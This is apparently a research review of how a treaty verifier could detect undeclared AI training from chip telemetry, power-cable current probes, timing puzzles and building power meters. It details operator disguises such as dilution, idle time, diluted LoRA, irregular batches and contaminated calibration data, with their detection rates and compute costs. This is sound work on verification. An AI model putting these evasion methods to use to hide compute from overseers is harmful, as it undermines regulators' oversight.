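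Until then, the verifier would rely on the existing classifier, which in round 3 caught only about half of the training presented as inference, even after two rounds of retraining. The held-out rates are higher partly because the classifier had learned from similar disguises in the same round. Rahman and Tajdari also changed the features between rounds. They added the relationship between power and memory use after round 3, and features describing how memory fills at the start of a job after round 5, because one disguise had exploited the lack of them. Holding a disguise out of the data does not remove its influence on features that the researchers chose after seeing it.

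Round 4 gives the strongest evidence that disguising training was getting harder. On a single chip, the existing classifier caught each new disguise at least 83 percent of the time, compared with a low of 48 percent in round 3. The classifier may have learned something general about training. The researchers may also have been running out of new ideas, since many of the round 4 disguises combined or extended earlier ones.

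In round 5, the researchers designed disguises with full knowledge of how the round 4 classifier worked, and the most successful escaped detection 94 percent of the time. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator and call it a disaster scenario. It may be more likely than that comparison suggests, because they publish their classifier and the workload code so that others can attack it, and an operator could train a similar one. Two classifiers with the same features and similar data are likely to miss some of the same disguises, so a verifier would need to keep its data and features secret as well as the finished classifier.

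### Detection by type of disguise

On average, the classifier detected 95.2 percent of a held-out family when the operator did not know how the classifier worked. Including the two families from round 5 lowers the average to 92.2 percent. These averages give each family equal weight, whether it has one variant or eleven. The table sorts the 20 families into broader groups, with group averages calculated from the published family rates.

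| Type of disguise | Families | Average held-out rate | Lowest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle time and changes in chip activity | 7 | 89.9% | 59.1% |
| Reduced memory use | 2 | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Imitation of, or mixing with, other workloads | 2 | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Training presented as inference, including dilution | 3 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| Altered communication across several chips | 4 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
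| Knowledge of the classifier | 2 | 65.0% | 42.6% |

Imitating scientific computing or mining worked badly. This is somewhat reassuring for the two-stage design, because these disguises would have to get past the stage that still relies on levels. The undisguised data included 65 scientific computing runs and 36 mining runs, so the classifier had plenty of real examples to compare with the imitations.

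Among the disguises that needed no inside knowledge, training that kept the chip lightly used had the lowest detection rate, at 59.1 percent. Plain idle time was much easier to detect, at 97.6 percent on average, and it wastes a lot of chip time. In the most extreme idle-time variant, the chip trained for only a twentieth of the time, so the compute multiplier would be about 20 by the formula for cover work.

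Dilution with inference escaped detection more often, and the average detection rate over four variants was 87.3 percent. If an inference batch takes a third of the compute of a training batch of the same size, these variants would multiply the operator's compute by about 1.7 to 7.7. Even at the low end, the operator would use two-thirds more compute, and the verifier would still have a good chance of noticing. But the published average does not show whether the windows that escaped came mostly from the lightly or the heavily diluted variants. If both escaped equally often, dilution would be a much more compute-efficient disguise than the average suggests.

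The classifier detected disguised runs on several chips at rates of 99.6 percent or higher. This result matters more than the single-chip results for a treaty aimed at large runs, which cannot fit on one chip. Rahman and Tajdari attribute it to the heavy traffic between chips during training. They say the classifier learned to recognize this traffic over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between accelerators. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink, and the two traffic readings cover PCIe, which connects the chip to the rest of the server. The classifier could therefore have detected only side effects of NVLink traffic, such as changes in power or activity while the chips exchanged data. The result also rests on six variants, all run inside a single server.

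Detection was lowest, at 42.6 percent, when the operator knew an earlier version of the classifier and was hiding light fine-tuning. When an operator with the same knowledge hid full-model training, the classifier detected it 87.4 percent of the time.

### What the disguises cost

Rahman and Tajdari did not measure how much any disguise slows training or impairs learning, so their view that evasion is uneconomic at frontier scale remains an inference. The multipliers above are calculated and assume that nothing else slows the run. Nobody can yet plot the detection rate of these 20 families against the extra compute they require, and a verifier would need that comparison to know which disguises a rational operator would choose.

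They did record one overhead of disguise, which was extra power use outside the chip. For 49 of the workloads, run on a desktop computer with a single chip, they measured the machine's total power draw with a smart plug and subtracted the power that the chip itself reported. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific jobs, but 180 to 230 watts for four families of disguise, because the disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder.

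An extra 100 to 160 watts raises the operator's electricity bill but takes no accelerator time, so it is a minor cost. It is more useful as evidence of the disguise, because a meter at the plug registers the main processor's work and on-chip telemetry does not. An operator who had tuned the disguise against the classifier alone might not think to hide the extra power. It is unclear how well this would carry over to a data center. In a server with eight accelerators, the main processors are busy with many tasks, and a more efficient version of the disguise might need less of their time.

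The plug also provided a small test of whether an outside meter can confirm the chip's own power readings. For honest workloads, each additional watt the chip reported corresponded to 0.97 watts at the wall, so the chip's readings were about right. However, the fit had a typical error of 38 watts. On this equipment, an operator who forged the chip's readings by less than that would have been hard to catch by comparing single readings.

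### From eight chips to a data center

The largest machine in the experiments had eight accelerators. A run on thousands of chips also sends data between servers, over a different kind of network. Rahman and Tajdari think training will probably remain highly distinctive at that scale because of the communication it requires. That is plausible, but readings taken once a second can capture only cycles longer than two seconds. Although a large run has a slower and more regular rhythm than the small jobs in their data, its cadence of about one iteration a second is still too fast for this sampling rate, and may appear as a blur or as a false, slower rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest testing other sampling rates in future work.

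The data also cover few permitted workloads. Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference for many simultaneous users, data processing or predictive analytics. Serving many users at once is AI companies' main use of chips besides training, and it is the use that Scher and colleagues most want their draft treaty to protect. The 3.06 percent false-alarm rate is an average over idle chips, mining, rendering and single inference jobs, so the rate for a busy commercial service could be higher or lower.

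Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips, although large amounts of AI computing run on chips that Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design. All the disguises used PyTorch, the standard software library for training neural networks. They did not test low-level programs written for the chip, which would give a skilled operator finer control over how the work looks from outside. The results also hold only if the readings are genuine, and an operator who controls the server could falsify them on today's chips.

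### What monitoring costs the verifier

The nine readings cost almost nothing to collect. A site with 10,000 chips would produce about 90,000 numbers a second, which one ordinary server could store. The main costs are protecting the readings from tampering and following up false alarms.

More detailed measurements take far more resources. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the chip's internal performance counters to check whether an operator is running a model of the size it claims. The counters record, for example, how much data each calculation loads from memory. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests of false claims about a model's minimum or maximum size, with the claimed limit 25 percent above or below the real one, and of an operator splitting up the calculations to make a large model look small. Rahman and Tajdari report that the method identifies inference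 workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. They do not compare this directly with their own result, because telling one inference job from another is a different task from telling inference from training.

Xu and colleagues read the counters with Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiling tool. According to MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance*, developers use it to see what a selected kernel, a single program running on the chip, is doing internally. Rahman and Tajdari put the overhead of using it to monitor everything a chip does at 1,200 to 5,300 percent, so monitored work takes 13 to 54 times as long as normal.

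Profiling all work in this way would burden honest operators more than most disguises burden dishonest ones. The highest multiplier among the figures converted earlier was 3.67. The profiler may still be useful for spot checks, because profiling a random 0.1 percent of the work would cause an average slowdown of 1.2 to 5.3 percent. But an operator who controls the server would notice the slowdown as soon as a check began, and might switch to permitted work until it ended.

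### Testing a chip without trusting its readings

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the assumption that the operator may have modified both the server and the chip. In that case, no reading from either is reliable. Instead of collecting readings, their verifier sends the chip a task with a random ingredient, so that the operator cannot prepare the answer in advance, and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. They tested four kinds of task:

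- A search puzzle makes the chip try many inputs until one gives an output below a set target. The verifier can check the answer with a single calculation.
- A sequential puzzle is a long chain of calculations in which every step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors does not speed it up.
- A matrix puzzle uses the specialized units that handle over 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models.
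- A memory test fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for an answer that depends on that data. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a much slower connection.

The puzzles slowed down when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally slowed them more. The memory test gave the clearest signal. With 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100, the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer if the data had left the chip's memory. A language model with 72 billion weights was too large to share the chip with the test data, so it pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

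The puzzles measure the chip's spare capacity with varying precision. Solving times for the search puzzle are random, with a standard deviation as large as their average, so the average of n solving times has a relative error of about 1/√n. After 20 puzzles, the smallest number Monfared and colleagues recommend, the error is about 22 percent. A verifier would need about 900 puzzles to detect, at three standard deviations, a hidden job that slows them by 10 percent. The sequential puzzle takes almost the same time on every run, so it needs far fewer repetitions.

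These tests do not identify training. Monfared and colleagues ran them only alongside inference and did not measure detection or false-alarm rates. A late answer shows that something else is using the chip, which is strong evidence of undeclared work if the operator has declared the chip idle. If the chip is permitted to run inference, the verifier would first have to know how much delay the declared work should cause. The memory test can also miss a smaller model, because 60 gigabytes of test data on an 80-gigabyte H100 leave 20 gigabytes that such a model could use without delaying the answer.

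These tests also burden the verifier, or the honest operator, more than reading telemetry does. In ten-minute trials with a language model running, the puzzles, which ran continuously, raised power consumption and noticeably reduced the number of tokens the model produced. The memory test, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on either, but it occupies memory that an honest operator with a large model needs. Monfared and colleagues see this as a deterrent, since an operator who keeps the test data in place has less memory for hidden work and must run it more slowly. They did not measure how much more slowly.

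The answers do not identify the individual chip, either. Monfared and colleagues propose using small rounding differences between chip designs to confirm that the answer comes from the right model of accelerator, but two H100s would give the same result. An operator could use undeclared H100s to answer for the declared ones, so a verifier who relies on these tests still needs an accurate count of the chips.

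## Power-probe experiments on a single accelerator

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center accelerator, and tried to identify the type of workload from the current alone. An operator cannot forge these readings in software, so disguising the workload from the probe means changing the computation itself.

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that closes around a cable without cutting it. A changing current in the cable creates a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the loop. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe registers only fluctuations faster than about 34 per second and cannot measure how much energy the chip uses. Slower changes show up indirectly, because the fast fluctuations grow when the chip works hard and shrink when it waits. Gargiulo and Kulp track these slower changes using the envelope,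 the typical size of the fluctuations in each 2-millisecond slice of the recording.

Each recording captures five seconds of current at about 10 million readings a second. The 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, Fourier transforms and copying memory. Each language model ran as inference and as three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights of a finished model; LoRA; and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update. Another 680 recordings cover the same 17 models training under four disguises. Together, the recordings last a little over two hours.

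### Why the optimizer update stands out

The forward and backward passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. During the optimizer update, the chip fetches each weight from memory along with its gradient and some stored history, does a little arithmetic, and writes the results back. *FORGE* (2026), a paper about reducing training memory, explains that memory bandwidth limits the speed of this step because the chip moves many bytes for each arithmetic operation.

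Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. If each number takes four bytes, the update reads 16 bytes per weight and writes 12. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 224 gigabytes. An H200 would take about 47 milliseconds to move that much data at its rated 4.8 terabytes a second. The arithmetic, roughly a dozen operations per weight, would take less than 2 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for most of the update, and the current drops.

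Gargiulo and Kulp found this drop in their recordings. Power fluctuates less during the update than during the computation around it, and the fluctuations are concentrated at low frequencies. Almost all of the signal from AI work lies below 20 kHz, and the phases of the work differ most clearly below 200 Hz. Inference has no update to cause such a drop.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar models

The classifier has the same two stages as Rahman and Tajdari's, and each stage is a random forest. It uses 30 features. Twenty-two describe how the signal is spread across frequencies, and eight describe timing, such as how regularly the envelope repeats and how much of the recording is quiet. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current.

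Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on models that were absent from its training data. It correctly classified 97 percent of recordings as training, inference or non-AI work. Always answering "training" would have been correct for 55 percent of them. The macro-averaged F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights the three categories equally, was 0.955 out of 1.

The verifier can get most of this accuracy without an expensive recorder. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate from almost 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. This makes sense if the useful signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, since a recorder can capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate.

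The accuracy seems to depend on how the recordings are processed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reprocessed the same recordings at 200,000 readings a second, using 25 features instead of 30, and reached 90.8 percent accuracy. The lower sampling rate probably explains little of the gap, because Gargiulo and Kulp still got about 95 percent at a rate slightly below Kimpson's.

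Gargiulo and Kulp cite Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 percent as a held-out result, but it is the pooled figure, which covers workloads and disguises that the classifier had already seen. Rahman and Tajdari's closest counterpart to a test on unseen models is their 97.6 percent on held-out ordinary workloads. On undisguised work, then, the current probe and the chip's own telemetry perform about equally well.

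### Four disguises and their prices

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four categories of disguise for training. The first splits the optimizer update into smaller portions and runs inference between them. The second, throttling, deliberately slows the work. The third, dilution, mixes training with inference. The fourth, diluted LoRA, also mixes in inference but trains with low-rank adaptation, which makes small updates.

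The table gives the throughput penalty for the four models on which it was measured, with the compute multiplier in parentheses. The multipliers are calculated from the penalties with the earlier formula, on the assumption that the disguise doesn't change how much the model learns from each token. The last column is the held-out detection rate across all 17 models.

| Disguise | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B | GPT-OSS 20B | Detection rate |
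|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided optimizer update | 55.8% (2.3) | 54.7% (2.2) | 34.1% (1.5) | 28.1% (1.4) | at least 99% |
| Throttling | 39.1% (1.6) | 39.5% (1.7) | 39.4% (1.7) | 41.7% (1.7) | at least 99% |
| Dilution | 56.2% (2.3) | 54.9% (2.2) | 54.9% (2.2) | 48.1% (1.9) | at least 99% |
| Diluted LoRA | 69.3% (3.3) | 64.7% (2.8) | 61.9% (2.6) | 33.8% (1.5) | 48–88% |

An operator using one of the first three disguises would have needed 1.4 to 2.3 times the normal compute and gained almost no concealment from this classifier. Only diluted LoRA regularly evaded detection, and it also required the most compute on three of the four models.

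A single figure for the compute penalty of disguise would be misleading because the penalty varies by model. Dividing the optimizer update reduces throughput twice as much on Qwen3 4B as on GPT-OSS 20B. Of the four disguises, throttling has the lowest penalty on the two smaller models, and dividing the update has the lowest on the two larger ones. To judge what deters evasion, a verifier needs the lowest penalty among the disguises that work, measured on a model like the one the operator would train, rather than an average over the table.

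The four models also don't show how the penalty changes with size, because the largest, GPT-OSS 20B, is the only mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it uses only some of its weights for each token. In ordinary training of such a model, the forward and backward passes take little compute for its size, while the optimizer may still have to go through all the weights. If the update takes up more of the normal running time, a disguise that spreads it out or shrinks it would add a smaller relative penalty. That could explain the two low penalties, but one model is not enough to test it. Frontier developers widely use mixture-of-experts designs, so whether these designs lower the penalty matters more to a verifier than the results for the other three models.

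The penalties also depend on how heavily Gargiulo and Kulp applied each disguise. With dilution, the operator chooses how much inference to mix in, and a lighter mixture would have a smaller penalty but might be easier to detect. They measured only one version of each of the four disguises, so the table doesn't show how the penalty changes as a disguise is applied more or less heavily.

### The rule for diluted LoRA

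The classifier missed diluted LoRA because its features summarize the whole five-second recording. The optimizer update takes up only about 1 percent of that time, so it barely changes the averages. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test, which they call a rescue rule, that looks for one event anywhere in a recording the classifier has labeled as inference.

The rule first calculates the envelope e again, in finer slices of half a millisecond, and smooths it over 20 milliseconds to give ē. The depth of the deepest dip is

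1 − min(ē)/median(e)

A recording with a steady current has a depth near 0, and one in which the current briefly stops fluctuating has a depth near 1. The rule changes the label to training only if the depth exceeds a threshold and more than half of the signal in the dip is below 10,000 cycles a second. The second condition helps distinguish training from an idle chip, which is also quiet but has a smaller share of its remaining signal at low frequencies.

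Adding the rule raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98 percent. The median dip depth was about 0.68, well above the threshold in every version of the test. Mixing in more inference changes how often updates occur, but each update still has to move its data, so the dip remains visible.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule would add no false alarms in their ordinary recordings. When they calibrated the threshold on some ordinary recordings and tested the rule on others, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the version of the classifier. Each chip yields 17,280 five-second recordings a day, so an increase of 2.5 points would mean about 430 more false alarms per chip per day.

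The 98 percent is also a weaker result than the detection rates for the other disguises, because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after seeing diluted LoRA escape and did not test it against an operator who knew about it. The rule does force such an operator to hide a physical event as well as a statistical average, which is likely to take more compute.

### What low-rank adaptation cannot learn

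The multipliers for diluted LoRA also don't account for LoRA's limits on what the model can learn. Full fine-tuning can change every number in an m × n weight matrix independently, while LoRA changes the matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, of sizes m × r and r × n, where r is called the rank. The operator therefore trains r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 1 in 128.

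How much that matters depends on the task. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews the comparisons. Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, found that it matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, while training one ten-thousandth as many parameters. Another group found LoRA about two points behind on average across more than 100 tasks on a much smaller model. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues found larger gaps on code and mathematics. At ranks 16 and 64, LoRA was behind full fine-tuning in instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and continued pretraining, which trains it on large amounts of new text. At rank 256, it caught up only in instruction tuning.

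Some of the gap may come from poor settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) accepts that LoRA has fallen behind on hard programming and mathematics tasks but argues that ordinary LoRA may be enough with a well-chosen learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that models tuned with LoRA stay closer to what they learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning fits the new data more closely.

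The operator could raise the rank so that the adapter learns more, but that would weaken the disguise. Biderman and colleagues found that capturing 90 percent of the variation in a full fine-tuning update takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. If the typical rank is 16, the operator would need a rank between 160 and 1,600, and in the 4,096 × 4,096 example would train between 8 and 78 percent as many numbers as in full fine-tuning. The dip in the current would last 10 to 100 times as long, because the update's duration depends on how many numbers it moves. The multipliers of 1.5 to 3.3 are therefore a fair estimate for light fine-tuning and a lower bound for anything more ambitious.

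### Permitted work the classifier had not seen

The inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings resembles prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt. A real service also runs decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer one token at a time. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of accelerator power recordings, describes prefill as a short stretch of high power limited by computing speed, and decode as a longer stretch of lower power limited by memory bandwidth. The optimizer update in training also draws less power because it is limited by memory. A rule that looks for low-power, memory-limited moments might therefore raise more false alarms on a busy service than it did on prefill alone.

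Kimpson tried this kind of transfer on the same type of card, with a language model of 168 million weights. He followed Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe to build two classifiers from their data, one trained only on ordinary recordings and the other on both ordinary and disguised ones. Neither included the rescue rule. He tested both on his own recordings, which included co-location, a disguise in which training runs as a second program beside permitted inference. The table gives the share of windows that each classifier labeled as training.

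| Workload in Kimpson's recordings | Trained on ordinary work only | Also trained on disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Co-located training, two of three runs | 100% | 100% |
| Co-located training, the third run | 0% | 100% |
| Permitted decode | 0% | 0% |
| Permitted prefill | 2.4% | 100% |

Training the classifier on examples of disguise raised its detection of the third run from 0 to 100 percent, although none of the examples showed co-location. It also made the classifier label all permitted prefill as training, so an honest company would have set off an alarm whenever its chips were processing prompts. One likely reason is that most of the disguised recordings mix inference with training under the single label "training," so the classifier may have learned to treat prefill itself as a sign of training. Kimpson's equipment sampled more slowly and filtered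 the signal differently, and his version of the classifier was less accurate on the original data, so the exact numbers may not apply to Gargiulo and Kulp's own system.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Kimpson's own detector, which he calls a signature check, needs no examples of training. He recorded the chip doing the work the operator had declared (prefill, decode and idling) and fitted an isolation forest, a model that scores how much a new window differs from those recordings. The detector flags a window if it scores higher than 95 percent of the windows in a separate calibration recording of declared work.

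In 23.4 hours of recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows with disguised training across five categories of disguise. He also ran it as a continuous monitor on declared inference with 188 hidden bursts of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected every burst, typically within 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was decoding for only half an hour of that time, so the true rate of false alarms during service could be as high as six an hour.

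Kimpson did not measure how much the disguises reduced throughput. In the co-located runs, training took about a quarter, a half and three quarters of the chip's time, so the formula for cover work gives multipliers of at least 4, 2 and 1.3. One of these runs came close to escaping detection, with a lowest score of 0.658 against a threshold of 0.629. He did not record diluted LoRA, the hardest disguise to detect for Gargiulo and Kulp and for Rahman and Tajdari.

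The check depends entirely on the quality of the recordings of declared work, which the verifier makes while the operator runs the chip. If the verifier forgets to record a declared workload, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly when that workload runs, and someone will notice. A recording that the operator has contaminated with training is more dangerous. The threshold is the score that 5 percent of calibration windows exceed, so once training makes up about 5 percent of the calibration recording, the threshold rises to the scores that training produces. In Kimpson's test, this reduced detection of the hardest co-located run to zero and caused no extra alarms on declared work. The monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of plain training, so a verifier who tested it with an ordinary training job would have found nothing wrong.

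Kimpson concludes that the verifier must witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with samples of hidden training that closely resemble the declared work. A monitor based on a brief recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same decode workload on other days. The verifier would have to record many workloads at a company that serves many models to customers with changing habits, and Kimpson did not test how the effort grows.

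An alarm from this check means the chip did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during non-AI computations. If a rule permits scientific computing, the operator would have to declare each simulation and let the verifier record it first, or accept an investigation each time it ran one.

### One card and one cable

Both studies used a single accelerator, and their training recordings come from fine-tuning or small models. A frontier pretraining run performs the same optimizer update, so the dip should appear there too. But its chips also pause to exchange data, and nobody has tested a board-level probe on such a run. Five-second recordings also miss signs of training that appear over longer periods. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, for example, power fell to a low plateau whenever the fine-tuning job paused to save a copy of the model, and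 steady inference had no comparable drops.

Kimpson notes that the probe also misses some of the card's electricity, because it surrounds only the auxiliary power cable and the card draws additional current through its slot in the server. Measuring both would take a second sensor for each card. Kimpson and colleagues expect that verifiers will rarely get access to individual boards. The meters they consider realistic sit where electricity enters a rack or a building, take about ten readings a second, and measure a signal that the power equipment has already smoothed.

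## Facility power: simulated detection and measured learning cost

One chip's optimizer update causes a short dip in power that disappears in a data center's total. A pattern can be visible in that total only if thousands of chips produce it at the same moment, as they do in a large synchronized training run. Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a building's power meter could detect that pattern, first with no attempt to hide it and then under eight categories of disguise. They simulated the power readings but ran four of the disguises on a real accelerator to measure the slowdown.

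### The rhythm of a large run

In each iteration of a synchronous run, the chips compute at close to full power, then exchange results while many of their arithmetic units sit idle. Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled the resulting power swings in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study how they could disturb a regional grid. In their model, which draws on published measurements, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of it, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange.

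If 1,600 H100s drawing 700 watts each all drop by 30 percent together every second, the building's power falls by about 340 kilowatts each time. The same chips' power use also varies when they serve customers, but each chip handles its own requests, so the rises and falls largely cancel. Independent fluctuations of equal size add up in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, which is 40 for 1,600 chips, while synchronized ones add up in proportion to the number itself.

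The length of a training iteration varies over time because every chip has to wait for the slowest one. An iteration takes longer whenever a chip overheats and slows down or a network link becomes congested. An operator who wants to disguise training can increase this variation.

This wandering makes training harder to detect with tests that look for a single fixed frequency. Kimpson and colleagues tried a matched filter, a standard test that measures how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over the whole recording and looks for a peak. It detected 98 percent of runs with a steady cadence, 59 percent when the cadence typically wandered by 0.1 cycles per second, and 23 percent when it wandered by 0.4. The power swings were just as large, but they were spread over so many frequencies that none stood out.

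### Following a wandering cadence

Their own detector comes from passive sonar and from searches for the gravitational waves of spinning neutron stars, where the signal also drifts in frequency. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the sequence of hidden states, here the cadence at each moment, that best fits the noisy signal.

The tracker starts with a spectrogram, which shows how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency over time. It divides a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping 16-second frames and calculates the fluctuation strength S in each at 23 frequencies around one cycle per second.

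It then turns the spectrogram into a contrast map. For each frame, it compares the strength at each frequency with the median of all 23:

L = ln(S / median S)

A typical frequency has a contrast near 0, and one ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3. If the whole building gets busier and every frequency grows stronger by the same factor, the contrast doesn't change.

Finally, the tracker looks for the best slowly varying path through the map. A path picks one frequency in each frame. It earns the contrast at that frequency and pays a penalty of 1 for each step up or down between one frame and the next. With n frames, and kⱼ as the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, the score of the best path is

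V = (1/n) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Moving one step is worthwhile only if the contrast gained over the following frames exceeds 1. A path can therefore follow a drifting bright line, but it gains little by jumping between random bright spots. A five-minute map has about 10⁴⁹ possible paths. The algorithm finds the best one with about 18,500 comparisons, because at each frame it stores only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies.

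Even a recording with no training in it has a best path, which scored 0.73 in one simulated inference trace. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold at about 0.91, so that 1 percent of recordings without a large training run would exceed it. In their simulated facility, the large run draws 90 percent of the power that goes to computing, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison recordings, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs continue, so the threshold allows for some minor training.

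When the operator didn't disguise training, the tracker detected every run at low and moderate drift and 96 percent of runs at the largest drift. An idealized test that used the exact average frequency content of both kinds of recording, which no real verifier would have, detected every run. The tracker therefore had at most 4 percentage points of room to improve.

The 1 percent false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rates. Each test used 200 recordings with a large run and 200 without, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores among those without. The true rate could plausibly be about three times higher or lower.

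### The slowest meter that works

The verifier's meter needs speed more than accuracy. In the simulation, the inference load's own fluctuations were about 10,000 times stronger than the meter's noise, so a more precise instrument would hardly help. Kimpson and colleagues tested combinations of sampling rate and averaging time and found two requirements that the meter must meet together:

- The meter must take at least two readings a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent, and at one reading every two seconds it was no better than chance.
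- Each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. With half-second averages, detection was still 94 percent. With one-second averages it was 32 percent, because a reading that covers a complete cycle of the rhythm adds the high and low phases together and comes out nearly constant.

Two readings a second are enough for the tracker only because of aliasing, in which a rhythm too fast for the meter's sampling rate appears as a false, slower one. The tracker can still follow this slower rhythm. Many good meters filter out fast changes to prevent aliasing, and a meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

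Detection also depends on how much of the rhythm passes through the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter. Equipment that removed half of the swing near the cadence lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. Removing 90 percent or more reduced detection to between 45 and 63 percent in the worst cases.

Ordinary billing data fall far short of these requirements. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* describes records from UK Power Networks, an electricity distributor, that cover 96 data-center sites with one reading every half hour. A meter that meets the minimum takes 3,600 readings in that time. Standard utility meters can show a site switching on new capacity and may be good enough for checking its total energy, but a verifier who wants to see the cadence has to install a faster one.

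### Eight categories of disguise

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, and controls everything behind the meter but can't tamper with the meter. They tried 46 settings across eight categories of disguise. The table gives the tracker's lowest detection rate in each category, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute window, and the throughput loss where they measured it.

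| Category | Lowest detection rate | Throughput cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random idle time between iterations | 76% | 159% |
| Extra drift in the cadence | at least 97% | 356% |
| Irregular batch accumulation | 45% | about 0% |
| Iterations that start off the beat | 100% | not measured |
| A different cadence within the searched range | 100% | not measured |
| Smoother changes between high and low power | 100% | not measured |
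| Extra computation to fill the low-power phase | 100% | upper limits only |
| Dilution with other work | 100% | not measured |

The tracker caught at least 95 percent of runs in 43 of the 46 settings. Two of the three exceptions used random idle time. One hid 24 percent of windows and required 159 percent more time per trained token. The other required 375 percent more time and hid only 12 percent, so adding more idle time does not necessarily hide more windows. The extra-drift setting that worked best against simpler tests required 356 percent more time and would have gained the operator almost nothing against the tracker.

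Detection rates depended heavily on the choice of detector. Seven of the eight categories of disguise, at their stronger settings, hid a large share of runs from the better of two fixed-frequency tests. A verifier with a suitable meter who analyzed its readings with a standard frequency test would have missed most runs under several of these disguises.

The perfect score against dilution is only limited evidence that the tracker can detect a diluted run. When the simulated operator reduced the large run's share of the load, the power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs and none of it to inference. The tracker may have been detecting those jobs' own rhythms. The large run's share also never fell below a fifth. A run on 1,600 chips, large enough to reach the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in a week, would be less than 2 percent of the load at a site with 100,000 chips.

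Such a run may still be visible. If each of the other 98,400 chips fluctuated independently by about 100 watts, their combined fluctuation would be about 31 kilowatts, a tenth of the training run's swing. In real services, the fluctuations are not fully independent, because customers' demand rises and falls together and some servers process requests in regular batches, so this estimate may not hold. The tracker has not been tested on a small run inside a large inference business, although this is probably the case that matters most for a low limit on training.

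### What irregular batches cost the operator

Many training runs already use gradient accumulation, which processes several small batches before each update. The third exception varies the number of batches from one update to the next, which changes the length of each iteration and blurs the regular rhythm. At its strongest setting, this disguise hid 55 percent of windows with no measurable loss of throughput, because the chips never sit idle. It was the only exception to hide more than half the windows.

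None of the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested with their current probe varied the amount of real work per iteration. The throughput losses they measured, 28 to 69 percent, therefore don't apply to this disguise, and an operator who looked only at speed would conclude that it had no penalty.

Instead, the disguise reduces how much the model learns. In the version that hid 55 percent of windows, a few oversized batches used so many tokens that the model received only about a third as many updates per token as in ordinary training.

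To measure how much the disguise reduces learning per token, Kimpson and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 400 million tokens of educational web text. The ordinary and disguised runs used the same small batches in the same order and differed only in how many went into each update. Each run was repeated three times from different random starting points. The disguised model needed 267 ± 33 percent more tokens to reach the same loss, so ordinary training would have reached the disguised model's final loss with about 109 million tokens.

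McCandlish and colleagues' large-batch formula had predicted 163 percent, compared with the measured 267 percent. The gap is about three times the stated uncertainty, so chance probably doesn't explain it. One likely reason is that the formula assumes a step size tuned to each batch size, while the experiment used the ordinary step-size schedule for all of them. A skilled operator who retuned this version could probably get the cost below 267 percent, perhaps close to the prediction.

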